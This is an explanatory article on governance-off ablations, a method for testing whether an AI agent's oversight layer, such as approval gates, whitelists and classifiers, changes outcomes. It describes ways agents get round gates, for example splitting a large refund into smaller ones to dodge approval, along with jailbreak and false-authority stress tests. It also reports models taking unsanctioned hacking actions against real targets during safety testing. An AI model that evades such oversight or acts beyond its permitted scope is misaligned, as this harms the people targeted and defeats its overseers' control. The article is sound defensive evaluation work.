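# Governance-off ablations: testing whether an AI agent's guardrails change what happens

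## Guardrails, ablations and the two kinds of test suite

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can move money, change records or send messages. Developers usually surround the model with rules, filters and approval steps, called guardrails or governance. Together these form the *oversight layer*, which is everything outside the model that can allow, block, change or escalate the agent's actions.

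A *governance-off ablation* tests whether an AI agent's oversight layer changes what happens. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with the layer active, then again with only the layer disabled, and compares the outcomes. The results are easy to misread, because a layer can judge every case correctly and still change nothing, or change a great deal but only on tasks that almost never come up.

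### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces output, and other software has to act on it. The developer therefore sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. One sample tool in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide issues refunds for lost orders.

Suppose a shop runs such an agent with tools to look up an order, issue a refund and message the customer. The agent can refund up to $100 by itself, and anything larger needs a supervisor's approval. A customer writes that a $240 coat never arrived. The shop's application passes the message and the tool list to the model, which returns a structured request to look up the order. The application runs the lookup and sends the record back to the model. The model then returns a request to refund $240.

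No money has moved yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." It sends a request, the application's code or the provider's server carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

The oversight layer runs between the request and its execution. One component of the layer, a *gate*, gives a verdict on a single proposed action. The shop's gate compares 240 with 100 and holds the call until a supervisor answers. If the supervisor agrees, the application calls the payment system. Otherwise, it returns a refusal notice instead of a payment confirmation, and the model continues with that notice in its context.

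This only works if the gate checks every action before it runs. A model can emit several calls in one reply, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it will, so a gate that checks only the first call misses the others. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the provider's own servers, and the work is usually complete before the application receives any of it. A gate inside the application can log such an action but cannot prevent it. A well-formed request may also still be forbidden, since a $240 refund fits the tool's schema as well as a $40 refund does.

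### What an oversight layer contains

Fixed rules, such as the $100 limit, check the fields of a request against a written policy. Model-based classifiers assess the request and its context where no simple rule would fit, for instance to judge whether a customer's story looks like fraud. Human approval leaves the decision to a person. Trial runs test a proposed change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, before anyone commits it. Rollback restores the earlier state after a change goes wrong.

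The last two make the most sense when the agent changes something lasting. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs its own written procedures after a failure. A proposed repair must pass rule checks and then up to eight sandboxed runs, with a pass mark of 80% in the strict setting. The system automatically withdraws a repair if its trust score falls below 0.3 over ten tasks.

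A fixed rule always returns the same verdict on the same input, but a language model acting as judge may not. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a benchmark of forbidden tool calls, uses deterministic rules as its policies, which keeps that variation out of its main measure.

Some layers also monitor an action while it is running, which matters most for robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared their layer with five baselines in simulation. Filtering before execution worked equally well in every method that had a governance component, but only their layer detected trouble during execution. Its detection rate was 61.3%, against zero for the baselines. They keep all these functions outside the agent, so an engineer can test or reconfigure the layer without modifying the model. This separation also makes a clean ablation possible. An instruction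 in the agent's prompt is harder to classify as a guardrail that can be switched off, because removing it changes the model's input.

### Where ablation comes from

To ablate is to remove a part and see what changes. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Pierre Flourens did this to the nervous systems of animals. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. As Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, he reasoned that removing components can show what each contributes, which is often unclear even in a deliberately engineered system. The method requires a system that still runs with the part missing, as a refund agent does without its approval rule. Hütten and colleagues add that ablations in deep learning often serve to justify a design choice after the fact. The same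 caution applies here, because Cartagena and Teixeira, Hakim and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues all tested layers they had built themselves.

### The on, off and observe-only arms

The *on arm* is the set of runs with the oversight layer active, and the *off arm* is the set with it disabled. Some studies add an *observe-only arm*, in which the layer records the verdict it would have given but never intervenes. In the shop's on arm, the $240 refund waits for a supervisor. In the off arm, the application pays it. In the observe-only arm, the application also pays it, and the layer logs that the gate would have held the call.

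Cartagena and Teixeira used all three, calling them Enforce, Unmonitored and Observe. For the Unmonitored runs they loaded no layer. In Observe mode the rules logged violations, but the prompt, tool descriptions and tool responses were the same as in the Unmonitored runs. In Enforce mode the rules blocked forbidden calls, returned denial messages and stripped personal data from tool responses.

The observe-only arm records where the layer would have intervened, which the tester would have to reconstruct from a bare off arm. It cannot replace the on arm, because once a gate refuses a call, the refusal enters the model's context and the model may try another route, such as issuing three refunds of $80. An observe-only log does not capture that response, since no calls are refused in those runs.

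### Prepared cases and live tasks

A *synthetic decision suite* is a set of prepared cases with known correct verdicts, which the tester gives directly to the gate without involving an agent. For the shop, it might contain fifty written refund requests, each labelled with the correct verdict, such as "hold" for a $240 refund that nobody has approved or "allow" for a $40 refund for a lost parcel. *Mind the GAP* used 779 unit tests of this kind to check the functions that define forbidden calls. The functions had 100% precision and recall, meaning they flagged every forbidden call in the tests and no permitted one.

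In a *live suite*, the tester writes the customer's message and fills in the order records, but a model generates the actions during the run, and these may include calls that no one thought to prepare. A *routine suite* draws its live tasks from ordinary work, such as late parcels and wrong sizes. A *stress suite* contains live tasks that the tester builds to make the layer intervene, such as one in which a customer insists that a supervisor already approved the refund by phone.

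*Mind the GAP* uses mostly stress tests. For each of six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, Cartagena and Teixeira wrote seven scenarios requesting forbidden data, most of them using jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions), and two requesting only permitted data. More than three quarters of the 17,420 runs they analysed came from the forbidden-data scenarios. Those runs are little help in estimating how often a layer would intervene in a normal week.

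A "live" test usually means that a real model acts on mock tools, which return prepared data and touch nothing outside the test. The mock tools in *Mind the GAP* returned everything they held regardless of the query, and the personal data in them were planted markers. Qin and colleagues and Hakim and colleagues worked in simulation. No customers lost money and no one was hurt by a robot in any of these experiments. Hakim and colleagues call their recurring-failure stress tests "synthetic" because they injected the faults on purpose, but the agent still had to act on those tasks, so they are live suites by the definition above.

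In live runs, testers must also distinguish an *attempt*, an unsafe action that the agent tries, from a *completed effect*, an unsafe change that occurs in the environment. When the gate holds an unapproved $240 refund and the supervisor rejects it, the run contains an attempt but no completed effect. With a mock payment tool, a completed effect is at most an entry in a test ledger, but the tester can still count it.

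Whether a test counts attempts or outcomes can reverse the verdict on an enforcement layer. Cartagena and Teixeira scored attempts before the layer could act on them, and found no detectable difference in how often models attempted forbidden calls with enforcement on or off. Yet enforcement reduced the leakage of personal information in all six models. Counting attempts alone would have made the layer look useless. Since its job was to stop calls and redact data, leakage seems the fairer measure of its protective value. The attempt rate measures whether enforcement changed what the models tried to do.

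### Four questions inside one

"Do the guardrails matter?" combines four questions that need different evidence. In published studies, the answers can differ for the same system, as they do in Hakim and colleagues' tests of ANNEAL.

A synthetic decision suite most directly tests whether the gate decides correctly. *Decision accuracy* is the share of prepared cases on which the gate's verdict matches the label. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe actions that the gate allows, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose ten of the shop's fifty cases are unsafe and forty are acceptable. The gate allows two of the ten, perhaps because it reads the amount and ignores the currency, and it stops four of the forty, which a supervisor had already approved. Its miss rate is 20%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and its decision accuracy is 44 out of 50, or 88%.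 The shop would want to know both error rates, because a miss loses it money and a false alarm delays a customer, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

*Does it ever activate?* An *activation* is a point in a run where the layer intervenes or, in observe-only mode, would have intervened. Suppose the shop replays 200 ordinary conversations and only three contain a refund above $100. The rule doesn't activate in the other 197, so any difference there between the on arm and the off arm is probably noise from the model. Finding no overall difference between the arms on such a suite is therefore weak evidence about the rule.

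Testing whether a guardrail changes outcomes takes live runs with it on and off, because it can return correct verdicts without affecting what happens. The agent may have read the refund policy in its prompt and asked the supervisor without the gate's intervention, so the gate is right every time but adds nothing. Or the agent could split a $240 refund into three of $80. A rule about single payments would return three correct verdicts, and the customer would still receive the full sum without approval. The robot simulations show a milder version of this gap between verdicts and outcomes. Qin and colleagues report that their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions, but when conditions drifted during execution, unsafe behaviour still continued in 22.2% of cases, down from 100% without the layer.

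One safeguard can also hide the contribution of another when both catch the same cases, which is called *masking*. If the shop also has a fraud classifier that stops large refunds, a tester who removes only the approval rule may see no change and wrongly conclude that the rule has no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Disabling two units together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from disabling each one alone, which suggests that each unit had been compensating for the loss of the other.

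A model's own caution can hide a gate's effect in the same way, and that caution depends on the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira tested models with neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging prompts. The share of runs without forbidden attempts varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points in the most robust model and by 57 in the most sensitive. The same gate could therefore look redundant under one prompt and indispensable under another.

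*Is the change worth its cost?* An ablation can supply the quantities needed to answer this, but someone still has to put a price on them. For example, over 200 routine conversations in a busier month than the one above, the on arm might prevent one wrongful refund of $150 and send 30 requests to a supervisor, who spends four minutes on each. The rule would then save $150 but take two hours of staff time, plus whatever the shop loses when customers tire of waiting. On a stress suite of 200 attempted frauds, the same rule might stop 60 such refunds, worth $9,000, and seem well worth having. To judge whether the rule is worthwhile, the shop needs to know how often people actually attempt fraud, which neither suite measures.

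## Building the two arms: what is switched off and what stays the same

The off arm should differ from the on arm in only one respect, and most of the work in a governance-off ablation goes into ensuring this. An oversight layer tends to do several jobs, some of which help the agent. It also includes parts that few people would think of as guardrails, such as a sentence in the prompt, a warning in a tool's description or the wording of an error message.

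### Listing the components

The tester first lists every component, where it sits and what it changes. For the shop's refund agent, the list might contain the $100 rule, the queue in which supervisors approve or reject, the refusal notice returned to the model, a paragraph in the prompt explaining the refund policy, and the log. The tester then decides which of these to remove from the off arm.

The off arm removes the rule and the queue, which the shop wants to test, along with the refusal notice. It keeps the log, because without one there is no evidence of what the agent did. Whether to keep the paragraph in the prompt is harder to decide. Keeping it measures what the gate adds to an agent that already has the policy in its prompt, while removing it measures the combined effect of the gate and the instruction. Either measurement is reasonable, but the results can be very different, so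 the testers have to state which one they measured. "Off" is also ambiguous for systems that modify themselves. In ANNEAL, the self-repairing agent, it could mean removing the checks on repairs or removing the repairs altogether.

A test of CUGA, an open-source agent that IBM researchers built for office software, shows how much a loosely defined "off" can include. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on 26 business tasks with no policies, two policies and five policies. They used GPT-OSS-120B throughout and ran each setting three times. Average success rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five.

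This is weaker evidence for governance than it looks, because none of the five tested policies blocks anything. CUGA's policy system can block a request before the agent starts or pause a risky action until a person approves it. It can also add step-by-step instructions to the prompt or advice to a tool's description. The paper's appendix classes four of the tested policies as instructions and the fifth as tool advice, although the main text describes the first as a guard. That first policy lists what the available tools can and cannot answer, so that the agent declines questions outside their reach. Another contains a warning about 19 unreliable tools. A third defines the "usual" number of candidates for a job as the average, about 73. The agent had been returning the total, 2,913.

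Across all three runs, the agent passed 36 of 78 attempts without policies and 61 with all five. Fifteen of the 25 extra passes came from five tasks on which it had learned to say that no tool could answer the request. This help is useful, and some of it may well prevent trouble, but the arm without policies lacked documentation as well as restraint. The appendix also pairs each policy with a failure pattern and the tasks it fixed, all drawn from the same 26 tasks, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

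The remedy is to give both arms the instructions and tool advice, so that they differ only in whether the components that can block or pause an action are switched on. Shlomov and colleagues show such components in a demo, where a guard stops a request to delete every contact in a customer database, but their ablation does not test them.

### Holding everything else fixed

Once the list is settled, the tester keeps everything else the same in both arms: the model version, prompts, tool definitions, sampling settings, random seeds, time limits, tasks and scoring rules. If a provider hosts the model, it may update the model without changing its name, so the tester should record the exact version and alternate runs between the two arms. If all the on-arm tasks ran one week and all the off-arm tasks the next, the tester could mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of the layer.

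Runs can differ even when the settings are fixed. CUGA without policies solved 11, 13 and 12 of the 26 tasks in its three runs, with a clean database each time. Using the same seed in both arms helps only to a limited extent, because the models in the two arms receive different text after the gate's first refusal. Repeating the runs is the only reliable protection against this noise.

When the governance layer is slow, the time limit can affect the comparison. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built TaskVM, an interface through which a user specifies what an agent must change on screen and what it must leave alone. A separate verifier then checks the screen before the system marks a task complete. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents running the same model. It took 19,960 seconds, about 2.2 times as long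 as the simpler of the two. Under a tight shared limit, the governed runs would have run out of time first, and those failures would have looked like failures of governance. A tester can set a generous limit for both arms and report the time separately, or use the limit that will apply in practice and accept that slowness counts against the layer.

Both arms also need results for the same tasks. Another round of the TaskVM benchmark included a group of 21 tasks that emphasised interruptions, conflicts and rollbacks. The simpler agent passed 12 of the 21 (57%). TaskVM had usable results for only 14 and passed 10 of them (71%). If it had failed the other seven, its rate would have been 48%, below the simpler agent's. Yang and colleagues warn that the rates are not a matched comparison.

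The starting state matters as much as the settings. Suppose an off-arm run pays the $240 refund and nobody restores the order record. In the next run on that order, the agent finds the money already refunded and declines for a reason unrelated to the gate. The tester therefore resets databases, the agent's memory, conversation history, temporary files and any unused approvals between tasks.

A study can also freeze the agent's actions. In a TaskVM user study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window, with the same agent steps and errors in both. They rated their trust at 5.54 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat window, and better behaviour by the agent cannot explain the gap. But because the recording fixes the agent's actions in advance, this design cannot show whether oversight changes them. Replay suits questions about how people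 perceive a layer, while a governance-off ablation needs the agent to be free to act.

### A control-room assistant, taken apart

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) followed most of this procedure in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They built an assistant for operators of Greece's electricity transmission network. It works on a digital twin, a software model of the network that draws on real measurements, and none of its tools switches anything on the physical grid. An operator types a question, the language model picks one of nine approved tools and fills in the inputs, and conventional software does the calculation.

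The oversight layer enforces four rules on every run:

- Only tools on an approved list, the whitelist, may run.
- The agent may take at most five steps.
- Three tools with side effects, which start a simulation or a forecast, need the operator's approval.
- Every number the operator sees must come from the underlying software.

To enforce the rule about numbers, the layer gives each result a label such as F1. The model writes the label, and the layer replaces it with the value. The layer withholds any answer in which the model wrote a number itself.

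The test suite has 118 tasks, including ordinary questions about electricity demand, malformed requests, missing data, failing services and 14 adversarial inputs, such as a message falsely claiming authority to skip approval. With the full layer on, the main model, the small Mistral-Nemo 12B, completed 93.7% of 590 runs successfully, and all four rules held in every run. The rules also held in all 1,416 runs of a comparison across four models, although the models completed different numbers of tasks.

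The ablations removed one protection at a time, using an option that exists only for evaluation. Each ablation ran only the tasks that exercise the missing protection, three times each. Without the check on tool inputs, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through to execution, so something else in the system evidently rejected the other half. Without the step limit, only 45 of 78 runs stayed within five steps, and one made 14 calls. Without the approval gate, all 45 runs that should have waited for the operator went ahead. In each case, the measures tied to the other protections kept their normal values, which is good evidence that the option disabled only the intended protection.

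In the normal configuration, the test software plays the operator and approves what the model proposes, so on ordinary approval tasks the simulation or forecast runs in both arms. The off arm removes the point at which a person could have said no. The 45 out of 45 result shows that the model reliably requests these actions and that no other safeguard stops them. It doesn't measure how much the approval step is worth, because that would depend on how often a real operator refuses, and the test software approves everything.

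Two further versions each removed a whole component. One removed the oversight layer and kept the model and the tools. The other kept the layer but replaced the language model with a fixed, rule-based program that matches requests to tools. Each version ran the full suite three times, for a total of 354 runs. In the table, "answer tasks" are the 186 runs per version in which the operator wants information from the data.

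| | Full system | No oversight layer | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved side-effect action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Correct tool chosen, answer tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Success, answer tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Success, all tasks | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

The version without a language model broke none of the four rules, which supports the claim that the rules come from the layer. However, it failed all twelve multi-step tasks because it can choose only one action. The version without the layer chose the right tool almost as often as the full system, but in 94 of its 98 failures on answer tasks, it gave figures that the data did not support.

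The fall from 94.1% to 29.1% overstates what the layer does for the operator, though. The scoring rules for malformed requests, missing data, failing services and approvals require a structured message that only the layer can produce, so the version without it had to fail those tasks whatever the model did. Removing the layer also changed the model's input, since the model then received raw tool output and a prompt telling it to answer directly. When Mylonas and colleagues removed only the two components that handle numbers, unsupported figures reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs, compared with 94 of 186 without the whole layer. They attribute the larger loss to the layer as a whole. The CUGA comparison also changed several things at once, but here the separate ablations give a rough estimate of how much that affects the result.

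### Checking that the switch worked

A configuration file that lists a gate as disabled is weak evidence that the gate is actually off. When the whitelist was turned off in the grid study, all nine of the model's attempts to call unapproved tools got past the point where the check would have stopped them. None of the calls executed, because the model had used names of tools that didn't exist. The number of executed calls was therefore zero whether the whitelist was on or off, and that count alone could not distinguish a redundant whitelist from a broken switch.

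Mylonas and colleagues solved this with a *canary tool*, a harmless tool that is in the software but not on the whitelist. They never showed it to the model. A separate probe called it directly, and the call failed with the whitelist on and succeeded with it off. The probe can therefore check the switch even if the model never calls a tool outside the whitelist.

The shop could do the same with a short script that sends a $240 refund to the mock payment tool in each arm. The test ledger should show a payment in the off and observe-only arms but not in the on arm, and the observe-only log should contain the gate's verdict. A $40 refund should go through in every arm, which checks that the gate doesn't block everything. Running the script before and after each batch makes sense, in case a restart partway through restores the default settings.

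The tester also has to confirm that the danger was present, because an attack that fails to load looks the same as a successful defence. In the grid study, the test software recorded whether each planted fault or hostile instruction had reached the system, and treated a run as unscorable if the fault never appeared.

An arm can also break for reasons unrelated to oversight. The TaskVM benchmark included a scripted control that passed only 3 of 36 tasks. In 101 of its 108 runs across several rounds, it failed at the start because one component could not parse goals written in Chinese. Yang and colleagues reported the fault and declined to treat the script as a valid baseline. A comparison with the broken script would have made TaskVM look misleadingly good.

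### What an observe-only arm isolates

A plain off arm removes the governance layer entirely, so comparing it with the on arm measures all the layer's effects, including those of its interventions, the extra seconds a classifier takes, and any changes to the text the model reads. An observe-only arm keeps the layer running but stops it from intervening, so comparing it with the on arm isolates the effect of the interventions.

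The observe-only arm and the off arm should differ only by noise. If they differ by more than that, the layer is affecting the agent merely by running, perhaps because its delays push some tasks past their time limit. This check works only if the layer runs in its usual place and at its usual speed. A program that reads the logs overnight can supply the verdicts, but it won't delay the agent during the runs.

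Recorded verdicts also show what the gate would have stopped unnecessarily. The grid study has no full observe-only arm, but one of its ablations contains an equivalent. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off the check that withholds answers with typed figures, they still counted the answers it would have withheld. When the model received raw data instead of short summaries, the check would have withheld 60 of 132 answers. Nine of the 60 contained figures without support in the data, and the other 51 had broken the labelling rule in some other way. An ordinary off arm would have revealed the nine bad answers, but not that the check would also have withheld 51 harmless ones.

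Those 51 interventions might still have helped. The layer replaces a withheld answer with an automatic summary of the results, and task success on these runs was higher with the check on (113 of 132) than with it off (106 of 132), a difference that is not visible from the verdicts alone.

The count is easy to interpret here because the check acts on the final answer, and the model produced the same answers whether the check was on or off. The count is harder to interpret for a gate that acts in the middle of a task. Suppose the observe-only log shows a flag on a $240 refund and, ten minutes later, another on a $150 refund in the same conversation. In the on arm, the gate would have held the first payment, and the second request might never have come up. Only the first flag in each run is a fair guide to what would have reached the gate in the on arm. Later flags are still worth recording,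 but adding them all up can overstate how often the gate would have acted.

### Adding a sham gate

A difference between the on arm and the observe-only arm could come from blocking itself rather than from which actions the gate blocks. A gate that stops a third of an agent's refunds will prevent some bad ones even if it chooses them at random. Refusals may also make the agent more cautious afterwards, whatever their reason. A *sham gate* tests for this by blocking at random, at the same rate as the real gate and with the same refusal notice and delay.

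Suppose the shop's agent proposes 400 refunds on a stress suite and 100 of them are unsafe. The real gate stops 120, made up of 90 unsafe refunds and 30 acceptable ones. The sham gate therefore stops each refund with a probability of 120/400, or 30%. If interruptions have no other effect on the agent, the three arms should come out like this:

- **Off arm:** 100 unsafe refunds go through.
- **Sham arm:** about 70 go through, since random blocking stops 30% of them.
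- **On arm:** 10 go through.

The real gate prevents 90 unsafe refunds. Blocking at random would have prevented 30, so the gate's ability to pick out unsafe refunds accounts for the other 60. If only 40 unsafe refunds went through in the sham arm, the refusals would be changing the agent's behaviour, and the gate's ability to pick out unsafe refunds would account for only 30 of the 90. The shop might then get much of the benefit from a cheaper rule that just slows the agent down.

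To match the blocking rate, the shop has to run the on arm first and measure it. It should match the rate separately for each tool, because randomly blocking order lookups would cause failures in tasks that the real gate never affects. Agents also retry after a refusal, so the tester may need to match the number of stops in each task as well as the overall rate.

Neither Mylonas and colleagues nor Shlomov and colleagues used a sham gate, and the three modes in *Mind the GAP* do not include one. This hardly matters for some of the grid study's results, because its approval gate holds every call to three particular tools, and a gate that let some of those calls through at random would break the rule by definition. A sham arm is more informative when the outcome is money lost or tasks completed, and when the real gate has to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

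CUGA's tested policies block nothing, so the equivalent would be a sham instruction, a text of the same length with no useful content. In the full CUGA evaluation on these business tasks, the policies raised token use (roughly, the amount of text the model processes) from 3.7 million to 6.6 million with the same model. A sham instruction would show whether any of the improvement came from the extra text and processing alone.

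### What a missing arm costs

Some studies report a striking figure for a system with its safeguards off but no matching figure with them on. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These classifiers are filters that block dangerous uses of a model's hacking skills.

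The published comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much of the 29.2% attack rate the classifiers would remove. The numbers are compatible with Astra attacking in 29% of runs with the classifiers on, which would make them nearly useless against this behaviour, or in 1%, which would mean they prevent almost all of it. To find out, a tester would need to run Astra through the same simulations with the classifiers on.

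The final stage of the TaskVM research raises a milder version of the problem. Fourteen people from the earlier user study returned to use the system with a live model, on tasks they made up. Yang and colleagues present this stage as exploratory, and their introduction mentions no comparison interface for it. They report that participants used the recovery functions and asked for more. This suggests that people find the functions usable, but it can't show that the agent made fewer lasting mistakes because of them, since nobody knows how the same tasks would have gone without TaskVM. An ablation needs a comparison like the one in the replayed study, but with the agent free to act as it was in the live stage, rather than with its behaviour fixed.

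### Isolating the off arm

An off arm removes the guardrails that stop harmful actions, and an observe-only arm also lets those actions through. Both arms must therefore contain the agent by some means independent of the layer being tested.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. In July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly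 avoided, thanks to human vigilance. A second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI describes no matching set of runs with the classifiers on, so these runs were not an ablation, and the figure of 10 in 122 cannot be attributed to the missing classifiers alone. The open internet connection contributed, as did an error in the task instructions that made some runs appear unsolvable by legitimate means. For anyone building an off arm, the more useful detail is that the agents used a connection the testers had opened on purpose, rather than breaking out of their sandbox. The prompt, according to OpenAI, identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. These limits were set only in the prompt and were not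 enforced by the network.

A safer off arm starts with no outside connection. If a task needs one, the tester opens only the specific destinations it requires and supplies any downloads in advance. Accounts and passwords should be dummies that work nowhere else. AISI has since adopted similar principles, and now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside the permitted scope. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security systems detected unusual traffic, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

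Isolation protects the measurement as well as the public. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the later runs did not start from the same state. Resetting the test machines could not have fixed this, because the material was stored elsewhere.

The containment should be identical in every arm, or it becomes another difference between them. It can also hide the effect the tester is looking for. If a firewall stops every forbidden action in the off arm, the count of completed effects will be zero whether the layer is on or off. It is better to put a convincing imitation of the target, such as the shop's mock payment system, inside the sandbox and let the action succeed there. The firewall then blocks only actions aimed at something the tester failed to imitate, and any such attempt is a reason to stop the run.

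## Scoring the gate's decisions on synthetic cases

Running a synthetic decision suite can take minutes, because no agent is involved. Writing and labelling good cases takes much longer, and the score means little if the tester does either badly.

### Writing the cases

A case should contain everything the gate would see in real use. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), a study of a gate for business software, describes a proposed action by seven fields: who is acting, the operation, the resource it touches, the purpose, the context, the supporting evidence and the time. For the shop's refund agent, the context has to include earlier refunds on the same order. Without them, no gate could tell a single $80 refund from the third $80 refund on a $240 coat.

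The tester writes many of the cases by going through the written policy clause by clause. Each limit needs cases at the limit and on both sides of it, such as refunds of $99, $100 and $101. Each exception needs its own case, and so does an action that no rule mentions. The rest of the cases come from past failures. If an agent once got around the $100 rule by splitting a refund into three, the tester adds that sequence to the suite and keeps it there after the fix.

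Cases are most informative in matched pairs that differ only in the fact that makes the action unacceptable. For example, both cases in a pair might be a $240 refund with a supervisor's approval, but in one of them the approval is for a different order. A gate that only checks whether an approval exists will allow both, and a gate that holds everything above $100 will hold both, so each gets one of the two right.

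Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of this kind to test whether agents hold back when they should. The design works equally well for gates. The two versions in each pair differ only in the user's request, the state of the environment or the available tools. An agent scores on a pair only if it acts in the acceptable version and holds back in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

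The best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. A suite containing only acceptable tasks would not have shown that the models were worse at holding back.

Language models generated these pairs, so Liu and colleagues asked three people to check a sample of 100. The reviewers rated 96, 94 and 98 of them as well designed. A suite with even a few faulty cases in every hundred could not reliably distinguish a gate that is 97% accurate from one that is 99% accurate.

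### Cases whose right answer is "escalate"

The correct label for a case is "escalate" when the policy requires a person's decision or the facts don't settle the matter. For example, the shop's carrier may have recorded a delivery that the customer says never happened. If every case in the suite is clearly allowed or clearly forbidden, a gate that never escalates loses no points for it.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) extends the matched pair to a set of three. It includes 36 sets of banking cases, each with a permitted version, a forbidden version and one that lacks a necessary fact. In one set, a bank's referral offer ends on 15 September 2025, and an agent proposes to give a customer the tool for making a referral. The gate should allow the action if the clock reads 13 September, block it if the clock reads 17 September, and escalate if the clock is unavailable.

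The tester also has to define when escalation is wrong, or a gate that sends everything to a person will score well. Liu and colleagues identified two cases in which the agent should carry on. One is when a user knowingly overrides a default, because the user has not given contradictory instructions. The other is when a tool is broken but another can do the same job, such as when forwarding an email fails but sending a new one works.

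### Who labels the cases

The people who label the cases should not be the people who wrote the rules, because anyone who misread the policy when writing a rule is likely to repeat the mistake when labelling. The labellers need the policy and the facts of each case, but should not see the gate's verdicts. The tester should save those verdicts before seeing the labels. This step, called freezing the predictions, prevents the tester from adjusting the gate or disputing individual labels to make the verdicts and labels match.

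Mohsenzadegan and colleagues followed this procedure for 150 cases. They froze the predictions, then gave two annotators separate workbooks that contained neither the gate's verdicts nor the developers' draft labels. Each annotator recorded a decision, a confidence score and a reason for every case, without consulting the other. The researchers also stored a cryptographic fingerprint of each finished workbook, which would reveal any later change.

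With two labellers, the tester can measure how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the labellers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. When careful labellers disagree, the policy is often unclear. Asking the policy's owner for a ruling on a disputed case, or labelling it "escalate", is better than dropping it from the suite.

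### The table of verdicts and labels

A tester should report all nine combinations of the three possible verdicts and three possible labels, as Khatchadourian's results show. Khatchadourian tested two model-based gates on the 108 banking cases, running each case three times. The generative gate used a general language model that wrote out its decision, while the typed-choice gate used a model that picks from a fixed list of categories. The table counts the usable verdicts. Khatchadourian reports ten of these counts, and the other eight follow from the totals.

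| Correct label | Gate | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Generative | 106 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow | Typed-choice | 67 | 0 | 40 |
| Escalate | Generative | 6 | 56 | 45 |
| Escalate | Typed-choice | 36 | 2 | 70 |
| Block | Generative | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| Block | Typed-choice | 0 | 0 | 106 |

The generative gate's decision accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 54.5% for the typed-choice gate. The generative gate allowed a forbidden action twice, while the typed-choice gate never did. Counting only forbidden actions could therefore favor the less accurate gate, but that count leaves out the 36 actions it allowed when a necessary fact was missing.

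Most of the generative gate's errors were also fairly harmless. In 47 of its 55 errors, it blocked an action it should have escalated or escalated one it should have blocked, and the action did not run. To separate these from more serious errors, a tester can group the "escalate" and "block" labels together as actions the gate should not allow by itself. The generative gate's miss rate is then 8 out of 210, or 3.8%, and its false-alarm rate is zero. The typed-choice gate's miss rate is 16.8% and its false-alarm rate is 37.4%.

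The typed-choice gate was more consistent than the generative gate. In cases where all three verdicts were usable, an average of 98.7% of its verdicts matched the most common verdict for the case, compared with 93.1% for the generative gate. But the typed-choice gate was wrong all three times on 46 cases, compared with nine for the generative gate, so a tester who measured only consistency would have picked the worse gate.

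Khatchadourian cautions that no independent person has adjudicated the labels, which come from explicit rules written for the study. The 54.5% therefore measures how often the gate agreed with one reading of the bank's policies, not the gate's accuracy in real banking.

The denominator of a published error rate also needs checking. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide the number of wrongly allowed actions by the total number of cases in the suite. The shop's gate from the earlier example allowed two of ten unsafe refunds in a suite of fifty cases. Its miss rate is 20%, but its false-allow rate by their formula is 4%. Adding fifty harmless cases would halve the false-allow rate to 2% without improving the gate.

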